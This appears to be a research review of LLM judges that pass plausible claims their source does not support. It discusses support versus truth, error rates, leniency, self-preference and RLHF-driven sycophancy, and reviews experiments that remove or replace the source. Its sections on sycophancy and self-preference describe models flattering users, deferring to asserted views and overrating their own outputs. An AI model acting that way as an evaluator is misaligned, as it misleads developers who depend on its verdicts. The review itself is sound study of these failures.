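# LLM judges that reward fluent claims the source does not support

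## What it means for a claim to be supported, and what a judge is asked to decide

An LLM judge is a language model that reads another model's output and reports whether it is acceptable. Developers use judges to test chatbots, compare new models with old ones, and check answers before users see them. Often the answer has to rest on a particular source, such as a news article the model has summarised, a paper it has cited, or passages a search step has fetched for it (retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG). The judge then has to decide whether a careful reader could establish the answer's claims from that source. A recurring worry is that judges pass claims that read well and sound right but that the source does not establish.

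Developers give this job to a model mostly because of the volume of outputs. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, point out that expert annotators needed substantial effort to cover a few thousand outputs, which a deployed system can produce in seconds. Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Consensus*, spent an estimated 200 person-hours labelling the feedback that five models gave on 366 faulty student programs. Checking against a source adds work because, as Xu, Bansal and colleagues (2025) note in *Does Context Matter?*, a human checker must first understand a document that may be long and specialised.

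What a judge receives depends on who built the check. According to Kumar and colleagues, general-purpose judges get the user's prompt and the answer, sometimes with a scoring guide or a model answer, while judges built for grounding also get the source. In one of their examples, someone wanted to know what it costs, on average, to put a second floor on a house. The system replied that the three passages it had found did not settle the cost, although one of them gave a range per square foot. The reply was cautious and contained no sign of the mistake, and a judge given only the reply found nothing wrong with it in any of three runs. The same judge flagged the reply when it was also given the passages.

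A judge that scores one claim at a time can have a narrow job. In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had models answer clinical questions from medical guidelines and attach a verbatim quote to each claim. Their judge receives the question, one claim and the quotes cited for it. It returns brief reasoning, the span of the quote that backs the claim, and one of four verdicts: fully supported, partially supported, not supported, or contradicted. Under the prompt's rules, the judge may not use outside knowledge. It may use the question to learn which patient the claim is about, but never as evidence. When two verdicts fit equally well, it must pick the one that gives the claim less credit.

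Other judges compare two answers and pick the better one. Xu and colleagues' criteria for this choice, in order of priority, are whether refusing to answer was right, faithfulness to the source, completeness, and brevity. In one of their pairs, both answers correctly named the Minnesota Timberwolves as the winners of the 2015 NBA draft lottery. One also included the claim that the Los Angeles Lakers had the first pick in 2018, which a reader could not verify from the source, so the other answer should win. Because a comparison only ranks the answers, one of them wins even if both contain unsupported claims.

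### Support and truth

The most useful test of support comes from *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021). They count a statement as attributable to a source if an ordinary hearer would agree, with a chosen level of confidence, to the sentence "According to *the source*, *the statement*". They told their annotators to ignore whether the source was correct or trustworthy. If the source is wrong, a claim it supports can be false and a claim it contradicts can be true.

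Here is a short source, adapted from one of their examples:

> George Harrison (25 February 1943 – 29 November 2001) played lead guitar in the Beatles. His first solo album, *Wonderwall Music*, came out in November 1968.

Four claims about it show how support and truth come apart.

| Claim | Relation to the source | True in the world? | Correct verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harrison was 25 when *Wonderwall Music* came out. | Supported | Yes | Pass |
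| Harrison's first solo album came out in 1970. | Contradicted | No | Flag |
| Harrison grew up in Liverpool. | Absent | Yes | Flag |
| Harrison grew up in Manchester. | Absent | No | Flag |

A judge that never looks at the source and answers from parametric knowledge, which is what the model learned in training, would still get three of the four verdicts right. It would pass the first claim and flag the second and fourth. Its one error would be to pass the Liverpool claim, which is true but absent from the source. Claims of this kind are the hard case because a judge that checks truth and a judge that checks support give the same verdicts on the other three, so a test made only of claims like those cannot distinguish the two judges.

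Ding, Luo and colleagues (2025) express the same division in logical terms in *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness*. Here $D$ is the document, $E$ is outside knowledge of the world, $s$ is the sentence under test, and $\vDash$ means "logically implies". They assume that $D$ and $E$ do not conflict.

- Supported: $D \vDash s$.
- Contradicting: $D \vDash \neg s$.
- Out-Dependent: $D \nvDash s$, but $D$ and $E$ together imply $s$. This is the Liverpool claim.
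- Fabricated: $D$ implies neither $s$ nor its negation, and adding $E$ does not establish $s$ either. This covers the Manchester claim, and also claims whose truth nobody can settle.

Ding and colleagues labelled 2,044 sentences from model-written summaries and classed about 9% as Out-Dependent and 12% as fabricated. When they gave language models the definitions and asked them to sort the sentences, the models mostly labelled the Out-Dependent ones faithful.

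Unsupported claims in real answers can look harmless. *Not Wrong, But Untrue* (2025) describes models telling journalists that an article was "written for a general audience" when nothing in the article indicated its audience. Such claims can do more harm in law. Taranukhin and Shwartz (2026), in *Position*, imagine a user who has lost a federal case against the Department of Veterans Affairs and asks whether 30 days remain to appeal. An answer could cite the general 30-day rule, which is real and on topic, but a different clause gives 60 days when a federal agency is a party. The grading prompt in *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) addresses such cases by specifying that "[t]opical overlap alone is not support."

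A claim can also match its source only in part. Zhang and colleagues separate claims that overstate a point in the quote from claims that add a point the quote lacks. Turning "may consider" into "should" is an overstatement, as is turning an association into a cause or extending advice for one group of patients to everyone. A new dose or rationale is an addition. Under the strict definition used here, all of these claims are unsupported, even though the quote may support most of the sentence.

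### When inference and common knowledge may count

Checking the claim about Harrison's age takes a subtraction, but no reasonable person would call it unsupported for that reason. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (2020), an early study of invented content in summaries, does not count paraphrase, or anything a reader can infer from the document, as invented. The instructions in *RankJudge* (2026) also accept a conclusion that combines several statements, even if no single sentence states it, but reject extrapolation beyond them. *Co-Evolving Structured Knowledge and Reasoning in Language Models* (2026) is stricter. Inference must be strictly logical and use only the text, and a fact that can be confirmed only with outside knowledge counts as hallucinated.

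Support is harder to judge when a claim relies on common knowledge. In an example from Rashkin and colleagues, the source gives running times of 178, 179 and 201 minutes for three named films, and the claim is that the *Lord of the Rings* trilogy runs for 558 minutes. The times add up to 558, but the reader must also know that the three films make up the trilogy and assume that the claim concerns the theatrical versions. In an example from Ding and colleagues, the source describes Jack Nicklaus wearing a green jacket, and the summary says he won the Masters. Annotators can disagree about support in such cases, because a golf fan would see a paraphrase where someone else would see a new fact.

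I̶n̶ practice a check needs a rule, fixed before anyone scores anything.

Under a reasonable rule, a judge may use knowledge of the language, arithmetic and strict inference from the source, but may use background knowledge only where every intended reader has it and the claim does not mainly depend on it. The judge would then accept the running time claim for an audience of film fans but still flag the Liverpool claim, which consists entirely of an outside fact. Zhang and colleagues deal with part of the problem by removing common-knowledge framing before any claim reaches the judge.

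The rule must also specify which text counts as the source, because a claim that the attached quote does not fully support may be supported elsewhere in the same document. In the same study, Claude Opus 5 attached a verbatim quote to 98.0% of its claims, but the quotes fully supported only 37.1%. Counting support from the rest of the guideline sections that the model had read raised the figure to 85.1%.

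### Catch rate and false-alarm rate

A judge can miss an unsupported claim or flag a supported one, so evaluating it takes two numbers. The catch rate is the share of unsupported claims that it flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of supported claims that it flags. In the Harrison example, the last three claims count towards the catch rate and the first towards the false-alarm rate. The judge that works from memory catches two of the three unsupported claims and raises no false alarms. It misses only the Liverpool claim, so its catch rate would be 100% on a test without that claim.

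Balanced accuracy combines the two:

$$\text{balanced accuracy} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\text{catch rate} + (1 - \text{false-alarm rate})\big)$$

Chance is 0.5, and so is the score of a judge that passes everything. Plain accuracy is much more flattering. Jain and colleagues found that their judges typically passed over 96% of valid feedback and caught under 25% of invalid feedback, in data where only about 7.5% was invalid. A judge exactly at those limits would be right about 91% of the time, with a balanced accuracy of about 0.61. Passing everything would be right 92.5% of the time. (Their judges assessed feedback on code, so the rates need not carry over to claims about a source. The arithmetic does.)

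Readers who move between papers should check which class the researchers call "positive", because they do not agree.

| Work | "Positive" means | Name for the catch rate | A "false positive" is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jain and colleagues | The output is valid | True negative rate | A bad output that the judge passed |
| Ding and colleagues | The sentence is unfaithful | Recall | A faithful sentence that the judge flagged |
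| Kumar and colleagues | The text has a defect | Recall | A complaint about sound text |
| Taranukhin and Shwartz | The authority supports the claim | None given | An unsupported claim that the judge accepted |

A low false-positive rate can mean that a judge rarely flags supported claims or that it rarely accepts unsupported ones, depending on whether "positive" means unsupported or supported. Balanced accuracy is the same under either convention, but precision and the F1 score, which combines precision with recall, are not.

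### Three meanings of "sycophancy"

People often call a judge that passes bad claims sycophantic, but that word already has several meanings. *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* (Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 70 papers and surveyed 106 experts. 94.3% of the experts agreed that sycophancy is a significant problem in current systems, but they disagreed substantially about which behaviours qualify. Two sycophancy benchmarks rank Google's Gemini at opposite ends. One tests whether a model gives way to factual rebuttals, and the other tests whether it flatters and validates people who want advice.

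For judges, it helps to keep three things apart.

**Deference** is siding with a view because somebody has asserted it, and the word is best kept for this narrow sense. Kim and Khashabi, in *Challenging the Evaluator*, found that models endorse a user's counterargument more readily when it comes as a follow-up than when they weigh both positions at once. Most of the research concerns models as assistants, as *Jagged Judges* (2026) notes, and a judge often has no user with an opinion to defend, so the claim may be asserted only in the answer being judged.

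**Leniency** means that a judge passes a claim when in doubt, regardless of who makes it or how it is worded. Jain and colleagues call this "agreeableness bias" and define it by error rates. A lenient judge passes nearly all the good outputs but also most of the bad ones.

**Attraction to wording** means that a judge passes a claim because it sounds confident or looks polished. In *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) divide this into assertive tone, citations to authority, attractive formatting and concrete detail, and they list sycophancy separately, for answers that agree with or flatter the user. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) cites earlier work in which judges preferred eloquent but less accurate answers and justified the choice by praising the style.

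Deference to the user, leniency and a preference for confident wording are easy to confuse. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026), for example, has an entry for sycophancy that covers both answers that confirm existing beliefs and answers "stated assertively, even if factually wrong". But the three biases lead to different verdicts. If a user insists that a well-supported claim is wrong, a deferential judge flags the claim and a lenient one passes it. If someone rewrites an unsupported claim in flat, hesitant prose, the lenient judge still passes it, while a judge that prefers confident wording becomes more likely to flag it.

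### Judgment error and judgment bias

Zhou and colleagues also distinguish bias from error. They treat a verdict as a function of three inputs: $Q$, the quality that the task is about; $Z$, features of the answer that should not matter, such as tone or length; and $C$, the surrounding context. An ideal verdict depends on $Q$ alone. A judge shows *judgment bias* when changes in $Z$ or $C$ systematically change its verdict while $Q$ stays fixed. It makes a *judgment error* when it misjudges $Q$ because of limited knowledge or reasoning. In their example of an error, a judge prefers an answer that gives the square root of 36 as 7 because it missed the false arithmetic. Earlier researchers had classified such oversights as bias, along with mistakes over "familiar knowledge", but Zhou and colleagues classify both as errors.

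A judge that passes an unsupported claim may have made an error or shown a bias. If it passes the 1970 date for Harrison's album because it overlooked the date in the source, that is an error. If it flags the plain version of the claim but passes one that opens with "It is well documented that", that is a bias. We can tell which it was only by comparing the judge's verdicts on two versions of the claim that have the same support but different wording.

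The Liverpool claim is harder to classify under this scheme. A judge that passes it because the model learned the fact in training has misjudged support, and Zhou and colleagues would probably call that an error. But when the task is to check support, a claim's truth in the world is an irrelevant feature. The source contains nothing about either Liverpool or Manchester, so a judge that regularly passes the Liverpool claim and flags the Manchester one also meets their formal definition of bias.

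## Proposed explanations for why judges reward plausible but unsupported claims

A judge might accept the Liverpool claim because it was not given the source, because it learned in training where Harrison grew up, or because it accepts nearly every claim. Researchers have also attributed the error to the human ratings used to train models and to a bias toward text the model can easily predict. Several of these explanations can apply to the same judge. Distinguishing them matters because giving a judge the source would fix the first problem but not most of the others.

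### Missing information

Kumar and colleagues argue that a judge's input can limit its accuracy, however capable the model is. For example, if two biographies of Harrison differ only in that the first says he grew up in Liverpool, an answer that makes this claim should pass if it is based on the first and be flagged if it is based on the second. A judge that sees only the answer gets the same input in both cases, so its verdict will be wrong in one of them.

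The general result is the data-processing inequality, a theorem of information theory. In words, processing a signal can preserve or destroy what it reveals about something else, but cannot add to it. Let $W$ be the source, $X$ what the judge sees, and $V$ the verdict. If the source can affect the verdict only through what the judge sees, then

$$I(W;V) \le I(W;X)$$

where $I(A;B)$, the mutual information, measures how far knowing $A$ reduces uncertainty about $B$. If the answer alone gives no clue to what the source contains, the verdict cannot give one either, whichever model serves as the judge.

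In practice, an answer that contradicts itself is probably faulty whatever the source contains, and the judge may have seen the source, or something like it, in training. The judge can then also draw on memory for the facts, though Kumar and colleagues call that memory partial and unreliable. They did not estimate any information quantities, so the theorem suggests where errors will occur but not how many to expect.

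Lack of access to the source cannot by itself explain why a judge is too lenient. A judge that cannot distinguish supported from unsupported claims could pass them all or flag them all, and Kumar and colleagues' judges often flagged far too much when they lacked the source. If missing information is the problem, adding the source should widen the gap between the catch rate and the false-alarm rate. A judge that does just as badly with the source in its prompt must have some other fault.

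### Parametric knowledge

A judge that has the source may still check the claim against memory. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, asked judges to mark answers against a reference answer, which the researchers had sometimes replaced with a wrong one. For a question about Mowgli's main enemy in *The Jungle Book*, they changed the reference from Shere Khan to Bing Russell. The answer being judged also named Bing Russell, so it should have passed. GPT-4o wrote in its reasoning that the reference was wrong, that the answer repeated it, and that the right answer was Shere Khan, then marked the answer incorrect.

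The model had processed the reference and still contradicted it, so an instruction to read more carefully might not have helped. Kumar and colleagues suspect that showing the judge the question also contributes, because it leads the judge to recall its own answer and grade against that.

Reliance on memory causes false alarms as well as misses. In the Mowgli example, the judge rejected an answer that it should have passed. If memory is the reason for the errors, the judge should pass true claims that the source lacks, such as the Liverpool one, and flag false claims that the source supports. If it passes the Manchester claim as readily as the Liverpool one, even though the model can recall where Harrison grew up, memory is not the reason. The errors should also cluster on facts that the model recalls reliably. Lee and colleagues found that the problem almost vanished when the replacement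 reference matched the answer the judge would give from memory.

*Task Matters* (2025) raises the possibility that more capable models might be more prone to reward plausible but unsupported claims because they know more. However, GPT-5 was the least affected of the judges that Lee and colleagues tested.

### Preference training

Developers usually train a language model on human preferences after it has learned to predict text. Raters compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model is trained to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. If raters tend to prefer answers that agree with them or sound confident, the reward model learns to score such answers highly and the language model learns to write them. The same language model, used as a judge, might then favour such answers from other models.

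Much of this literature goes back to a 2023 study by Sharma and colleagues. According to *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), that study found sycophancy in all five assistants it covered and traced the behaviour to preference models that favour agreement.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when training makes the problem worse. In the standard idealised account, training turns the base model $\pi_{\text{base}}$ into

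$$\pi_\beta(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\beta r(x,y)}$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ an answer, $r$ the learned reward, and $\beta$ the strength of the push towards high reward. Agreement with a user's false belief becomes more common exactly when agreeing answers have a higher average value of $e^{\beta r}$ than correcting ones. When $\beta$ is small, it is enough to compare their average rewards.

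Suppose the base model agrees with a false belief in 20% of its answers, every agreeing answer earns one more unit of reward than every correction, and $\beta = 1$. Training multiplies the odds of agreement by $e$, raising them from 0.25 to 0.68, or about 40% of answers. If the base model agreed only 0.1% of the time, the rate would rise to about 0.3%. A modest bias in the ratings can therefore change the rate of agreement substantially if the base model gave both kinds of answer fairly often, but very little if it almost always gave the same kind.

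Bhattacharjee and colleagues measured how far answers in three public preference datasets validated the user. In Anthropic's HH-RLHF data, the preferred answer was the more agreeable one in 35.5% of pairs and the less agreeable one in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena and 1.5 in Community Alignment, and ties were the most common result in all three. Much of the preference was for agreeing with users who were right. On moral and interpersonal claims that the researchers' grader classed as invalid, Chatbot Arena voters favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points, while Community Alignment raters slightly favoured the less agreeable one. Raters evidently do not share a general preference for flattery, although models could still learn one from particular datasets.

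In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 versions of open models, from base models to finished assistants. They put a sentence such as "I think the answer is B" before a multiple-choice question and measured how far it shifted the log-odds towards B. Giving in when a user objects to an answer came mostly with post-training. But every base model already gave weight to a claim placed in the prompt, and gave more weight to a professor than to an unreliable stranger. Stronger wording from the user also generally moved the answer more. On one dataset, even the sentence "One of the listed options is B", which endorses nothing, had between half and all of the effect of a professor's endorsement.

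A judge is closer to the second case, because its prompt always contains the claim it has to check. If the results carry over to judges, some of a judge's readiness to accept a stated claim exists before any training on human ratings. Whether they do is far from certain, because Yao and colleagues mainly tested models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, on single-letter answers, and none of the tasks was judging. A direct test would have a base model and its post-trained version judge the same claims. If confident or agreeable wording sways both equally, preference training is not the cause.

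A judge's instructions can produce a similar effect even if its training is sound. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had a language model turn values such as supportiveness and social harmony into grading criteria, and trained a small model to score well on them. After 1,000 steps, it agreed inappropriately 2.95 percentage points more often than models trained on criteria that suppressed the same values. The researchers had chosen these values because they were likely to cause problems. Randomly chosen values increased inappropriate agreement in some cases and reduced it in others. A prompt that asks only whether a source supports a claim is less open to this effect, but many judges also grade helpfulness or tone in the same pass.

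### Familiarity

A judge may also favour text simply because the model finds it probable. The usual measure is perplexity. For a text of $T$ tokens (words or pieces of words),

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})\Big)$$

A perplexity of 10 means the model's average uncertainty about each token equals that of a choice among ten equally likely tokens. Low perplexity could raise judges' scores for unsupported claims in particular. A model that fills a gap in its source tends to use probable words, and a judge trained on similar data will probably assign those words high probability too.

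The idea that judges favour predictable text gained support as an explanation for self-preference, the tendency of a judge to overrate its own model's answers. In 2024, Stureborg and colleagues reported that judges gave higher scores to text with lower perplexity, and Wataoka and colleagues connected self-preference to perplexity. Panickssery and colleagues, also in 2024, instead connected self-preference to a model's ability to recognise its own writing.

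Self-preference is easy to mismeasure, because a model that rates its own answers highly may just write better ones. Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, dealt with this by collecting human scores for more than 5,000 answers and fitting a regression. Leaving out adjustments for the criterion and for random error, it has the form

$$\text{judge's score} = \delta_j + \beta_j \times \text{human score} + \gamma_j\,[\text{own answer}] + \lambda_j\,[\text{same family}]$$

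Here $\delta_j$ absorbs the general generosity of judge $j$, $\beta_j$ is how closely it tracks the human scores, and $\gamma_j$ is the bonus for its own answers. The last term covers answers by other models from the same developer's family. The GPT judges and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave themselves a bonus, two older Claude models gave almost none, and Llama 3 8B marked itself down. That last result is awkward for a simple familiarity account, under which nearly every judge should favour its own text. (The estimates pool six criteria, and the researchers warn that a judge's bias can differ between them.)

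Newer tests also suggest that perplexity explains only part of the preference. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) sorts answers into four groups by their perplexity to the judge. A ratio above 1 within a group means that self-preference remains after controlling for perplexity. In the group with the lowest perplexity, which holds the answers most familiar to the judge, the ratio was 1.48 on coding tasks and 1.03 on health questions. Familiarity could therefore account for nearly all of the effect on health questions but not on coding tasks. Self-preference was more closely linked to whether the judge recognised an answer as its own, with a ratio of 1.88 for recognised answers on coding tasks.

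*Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) compares a judge's preference between two answers with the difference in their perplexity. The correlation was only about −0.3 to −0.4, accounting for 9% to 16% of the variation. The judge was still more likely to choose an English answer than a Chinese one when the perplexity difference was the same.

Familiarity is hard to distinguish from parametric knowledge because well-known facts, such as "Harrison grew up in Liverpool", are also probable text. One way to separate them is to reword the claim awkwardly but just as confidently, as in "Liverpool was the place of Harrison's upbringing". A judge working from memory should still pass the claim because the fact is unchanged, whereas a judge influenced by familiarity should pass such rewordings less often. If the pass rate does not fall over many such pairs, the familiarity explanation is wrong for that judge.

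### Leniency

The simplest proposed explanation does not depend on what the claim says. In *Judging the Judges*, Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues (2024) had language models mark answers to 400 trivia questions against reference answers. They modelled each judge as applying the criterion and reaching the right verdict with probability $P_c$. Otherwise, the judge effectively guesses, saying "correct" with probability $P_+$ whether or not the answer is correct.

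The same model works for claims about a source if "correct" means "supported". A judge can flag a supported claim only by failing to apply the criterion and then having the coin come up "unsupported". It can pass an unsupported claim only by failing to apply the criterion and having the coin come up "supported". So

$$\text{false-alarm rate} = (1-P_c)(1-P_+)$$

$$\text{miss rate} = 1 - \text{catch rate} = (1-P_c)\,P_+$$

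Adding the two gives $1-P_c$. It follows that $P_c$ equals the catch rate minus the false-alarm rate, and balanced accuracy is $(1+P_c)/2$. Leniency does not affect balanced accuracy at all. It only determines how the errors divide between misses and false alarms:

$$P_+ = \frac{\text{miss rate}}{\text{miss rate} + \text{false-alarm rate}}$$

For Llama 3 70B, Thakur and colleagues estimated $P_c = 0.87$ and $P_+ = 0.90$. The miss rate is then $0.13 \times 0.90 = 11.7\%$ and the false-alarm rate is $0.13 \times 0.10 = 1.3\%$. If this judge checked 1,000 claims, 900 of them supported, it would pass about 12 of the 100 unsupported claims and flag about 12 of the 900 supported ones. These errors cancel, so the judge would still report the correct share of supported claims, 90%.

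Ten of the eleven language-model judges had a $P_+$ between 0.69 and 0.99. The other, JudgeLM 7B, was trained specifically to judge and had $P_c = 0.68$ and $P_+ = 0.19$. With those values, it would mark about 26% of correct answers as wrong and pass only 6% of wrong ones. The rates that Jain and colleagues reported for feedback on student code, taken at their limits, give $P_c = 0.21$ and $P_+ = 0.95$, so those judges were much more lenient than JudgeLM and much worse at telling correct answers from wrong ones.

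Fluent or familiar wording cannot explain every accepted answer, because some were not plausible. Llama 2 70B, whose $P_+$ was 0.99, passed a significant number of answers that consisted only of "Yes" or "Sure". Thakur and colleagues suspect that the judge sometimes evaluated a reference answer by mistake.

Judges are similarly generous with numerical ratings. Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, had 12 judges rate single answers without a reference. Some judges' ratings averaged between 7 and 8 out of 10, even for answers that had lost a comparison. This is limited evidence of leniency, because the worse of two answers can still be good.

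A weakness of the coin-flip model as an explanation is that its two parameters can fit the two error rates of any judge that catches unsupported claims more often than it flags supported ones. Thakur and colleagues checked the model by showing that $P_c$ correlates at 0.98 with Scott's $\pi$, a standard measure of agreement with human markers. But $P_c$ is itself a measure of agreement, and the check does not test $P_+$.

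The paper's error analysis suggests that no single pair of values for $P_c$ and $P_+$ works for every kind of claim. GPT-4 Turbo caught 98.3% of answers that named the wrong entity but only 33.9% of answers that were not specific enough. If $P_c$ and $P_+$ were constant, the two rates would be equal. $P_+$ is better read as an average over easy and hard cases. The hard cases here resemble claims that a source supports only in part.

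### What each explanation predicts

Changing the wording is the best of the three manipulations below for separating explanations about style from the others. Changing whether the source supports the claim, while keeping the claim the same, is the best way to detect reliance on memory. Each row describes a judge that has only the named fault.

| Explanation | If the source is removed | If the wording changes but the support does not | If the source changes so that a claim gains or loses support |
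|---|---|---|---|
| Missing information | The catch rate and false-alarm rate move together | No change while the judge has the source | The verdict follows the source if the judge has it, and stays the same if not |
| Parametric knowledge | Little change for facts the model knows | No change | Little change: true claims still pass and false ones still fail |
| Preference training | Confident or agreeable claims keep their advantage | Confident or agreeable versions pass more often, and the effect is larger than in the base model | The verdict tends to follow the source, but confident claims still pass more often |
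| Familiarity | Claims that echo the source's phrasing lose an advantage | More predictable versions pass more often, even if they are no more confident | The verdict changes only if the edit makes the claim more or less predictable |
| Leniency | $P_c$ falls, and both kinds of claim pass at a rate closer to $P_+$ | No change | The verdict follows the source with probability $P_c$, and is otherwise a pass at the same rate $P_+$ as before |

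## Experiments that withhold, replace or contradict the source

Researchers have tested judges by either removing the source from the prompt or replacing it with a text that conflicts with what the model learned in training. They keep the answer under review the same in both designs, so any change in the verdict beyond random variation between runs must come from the change to the source.

### Judging without the source

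Kumar and colleagues had three models, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, judge the same outputs with and without the source, keeping the rest of the prompt identical. Their cleanest test used 1,100 claims, half of them supported, from LLM-AggreFact, a collection of 11 datasets in which people have labelled whether a document supports each claim. The judges' balanced accuracy was between 0.565 and 0.587 without the document, not far above chance, and between 0.775 and 0.795 with it.

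A better model did not make up for the missing document. Opus costs 10 to 17 times as much as Gemini at list prices, but the best score any judge reached without the document (0.587) was far below the worst score with it (0.775).

The judges still made many errors when they had the source. Adding the document cut Gemini's false-alarm rate from 43% to 15%. Since its balanced accuracy rose from 0.575 to 0.795, its catch rate must have risen from about 58% to 74%, so it still passed roughly a quarter of the unsupported claims. In the coin-flip model of leniency, $P_c$ rose from 0.15 to 0.59 and $P_+$ from 0.49 to 0.63. Without the document, Gemini was mostly guessing, and its guesses were split about evenly between supported and unsupported. The document greatly reduced its errors, but a larger share of the remaining ones were lenient. Missing information therefore explains a large share of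 the errors here, but not the leniency.

Judges without a source more often flagged too much, so the reply about the cost of adding a second floor, which a judge passed when it lacked the source, is not typical. That reply comes from RAGTruth, a set of answers by retrieval systems in which annotators marked the errors. In RAGTruth answers that had no errors, judges without the passages flagged 73–80% of the text, and judges with them flagged 25–57%.

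News summaries from the FRANK dataset gave a similar result. Without the article, Gemini flagged 93% of the sentences that contained an error and 80% of those that did not. With the article, it flagged 84% and 31% respectively. The gap between the two rates grew from 13 to 53 percentage points, but anyone who measured only the first rate would have concluded that showing the judge the article did harm.

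On RAGTruth, the measured effect of providing the source depends heavily on the scoring method. The judges described errors in free text, so their complaints had to be matched to the errors that annotators had marked. When a small language model did the matching, the share of marked errors found rose from 65% without the source to 91% with it. When a program instead checked for overlap between the judge's quotations and the marked text, the share fell from 95% to 92%. A judge that quotes most of an answer will overlap with most of its errors, whether or not it has correctly identified any of them. The LLM-AggreFact result avoids this problem because the judge gives one verdict per claim.

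In some tasks the source barely helped. Adding it raised balanced accuracy from 0.614 to 0.639 on dialogue and from 0.689 to 0.700 on summaries of long documents, and both changes could be noise. In translations from English, showing the judge the original sentence lowered the share of errors it found by 7 points for German and 11 points for Russian. Kumar and colleagues suspect that the original sentence drew the judge's attention to whether the meaning carried over, in a language that the judge reads less well.

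Before the runs, the researchers recorded 83 predictions with numerical thresholds. They tested 81, of which 32 met their threshold and 50 went in the predicted direction. The log is in a private repository, so outsiders cannot yet check when the predictions were written. The predictions that held were mostly simple contrasts, such as every judge scoring at most 0.65 on LLM-AggreFact without the document and at least 0.75 with it. The researchers also used information theory to predict which items would benefit most from the source, but all of these attempts failed. The finding that judges need the source is much more secure than the theory built around it.

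### Generous without a reference, strict without a source

Research on grading often finds the opposite error. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) cites Chalamalasetti and Vajjala's *LLM judges can be too generous when there is no reference answer* (July 2026) for the finding that judges without a reference answer tend to give wrong answers too much credit. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026), a study of exam marking, likewise found that judges without a rubric gave higher scores and agreed less with one another. Nearly all of the rubric's value came from the official answer it contained.

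This may happen because a judge without a reference has to solve the problem itself, and if it cannot, it has no basis for rejecting a fluent wrong answer. A survey of legal grading, *SoK* (2026), cites earlier work in which such judges agreed with experts only on questions the judges could answer.

Kumar and colleagues instead gave their judges a prompt that listed the kinds of defect to look for. On RAGTruth and FRANK, they also ran each judge three times and counted a defect if any run reported it, which adds false alarms. A prompt that asks for defects may well make an uninformed judge stricter than a prompt that asks for a mark, but nobody has tested this directly by giving the same judges both prompts. Until someone does, the findings that judges are generous without a reference and harsh without a source are best read as specific to their set-ups.

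### Other texts in place of the source

Many test sets come with a reference answer, which developers may show the judge instead of a long source. *Source-Free MT Evaluation Is Not MT Evaluation* (2026) warns against treating the reference as equivalent to the source in machine translation. A judge that compares a translation only with the reference can agree well with human scores on average and still miss omissions, additions and ambiguities that only the source reveals.

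Kumar and colleagues measured the difference on FRANK, where every article has a summary written by a person. Gemini judged the same model-written summaries under four conditions:

| Shown with the summary | Catch rate | False-alarm rate | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 93% | 80% | 0.565 |
| Reference summary | about 95% | 85% | 0.552 |
| Article | 84% | 31% | 0.769 |
| Article and reference summary | 93% | 70% | 0.618 |

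The reference did not help the judge by itself, and showing it alongside the article removed most of the article's benefit. Two repeat runs gave almost the same scores. The reference probably failed to help because it is only one of many good summaries. If a sentence is faithful to the article but covers something the reference leaves out, a judge that compares the two summaries will find no support for it. Kumar and colleagues suggest that the judge relies on the reference because comparing two short texts is easier than finding the right passage in an article, though they did not test this.

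The result reversed for questions with a single right answer. On 500 pairs of right and wrong answers from HaluEval, another public dataset, Gemini's balanced accuracy was 0.645 with only the question and answer, 0.852 with the source text added, and 0.919 with the reference answer in place of the source. Some of the improvement with the reference is almost automatic, because a right answer repeats it. But the judge also detected slightly more of the wrong answers with the reference (88%) than with the source (85%).

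Even short factual questions can have right answers that the reference omits. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* examined 197 answers that a dataset's reference-based labels marked incorrect. Human annotators considered many of them correct. On these answers, judges that had only the references had a balanced error (the average of the false-positive and false-negative rates) of 0.316 to 0.346, compared with 0.156 for a grader that could also consult facts retrieved from Wikipedia. However, a simple reference-based judge did better than this grader on answers that the references accepted.

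A judge can find more errors with the wrong source than with no source. When Kumar and colleagues gave Gemini passages retrieved for a different question, it found 76% of the marked errors, up from 61% with no source, but its false alarms also rose from 12.4 to 20.9 per error-free answer. With the right passages, it found 92% of the errors and raised 7.5 false alarms per error-free answer. The wrong passages apparently led it to flag more text in general, and some of the extra flags happened to mark real errors.

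Showing the judge the question can also make it wrongly flag more correct answers. On HaluEval, Gemini flagged 54% of correct answers when it had the question but no source, and 20% when it had only the answer. Based on this result, Kumar and colleagues suspect that the question makes the judge recall its own answer, but the two prompts also differed in wording, so the question may not be the whole cause.

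For 166 RAGTruth answers, Kumar and colleagues selected the three source sentences nearest to each claim, about 11% of the text. The judge, Gemini, found 90.8% of the errors with only these sentences and 92.7% with the full source. The test required that false complaints not rise, but they rose from 3.36 to 3.73 per error-free answer, so it failed. When the researchers removed the selected sentences and left the rest, Gemini still found 87% of the errors, but false complaints nearly tripled. Much of the benefit of the selected sentences was that they kept Gemini from rejecting sound claims.

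This shortcut seems riskier for law or medicine, because the sentences nearest to a claim may state a general rule while an exception appears elsewhere, as in the appeal deadline example. RAGTruth's questions do not test that case specifically.

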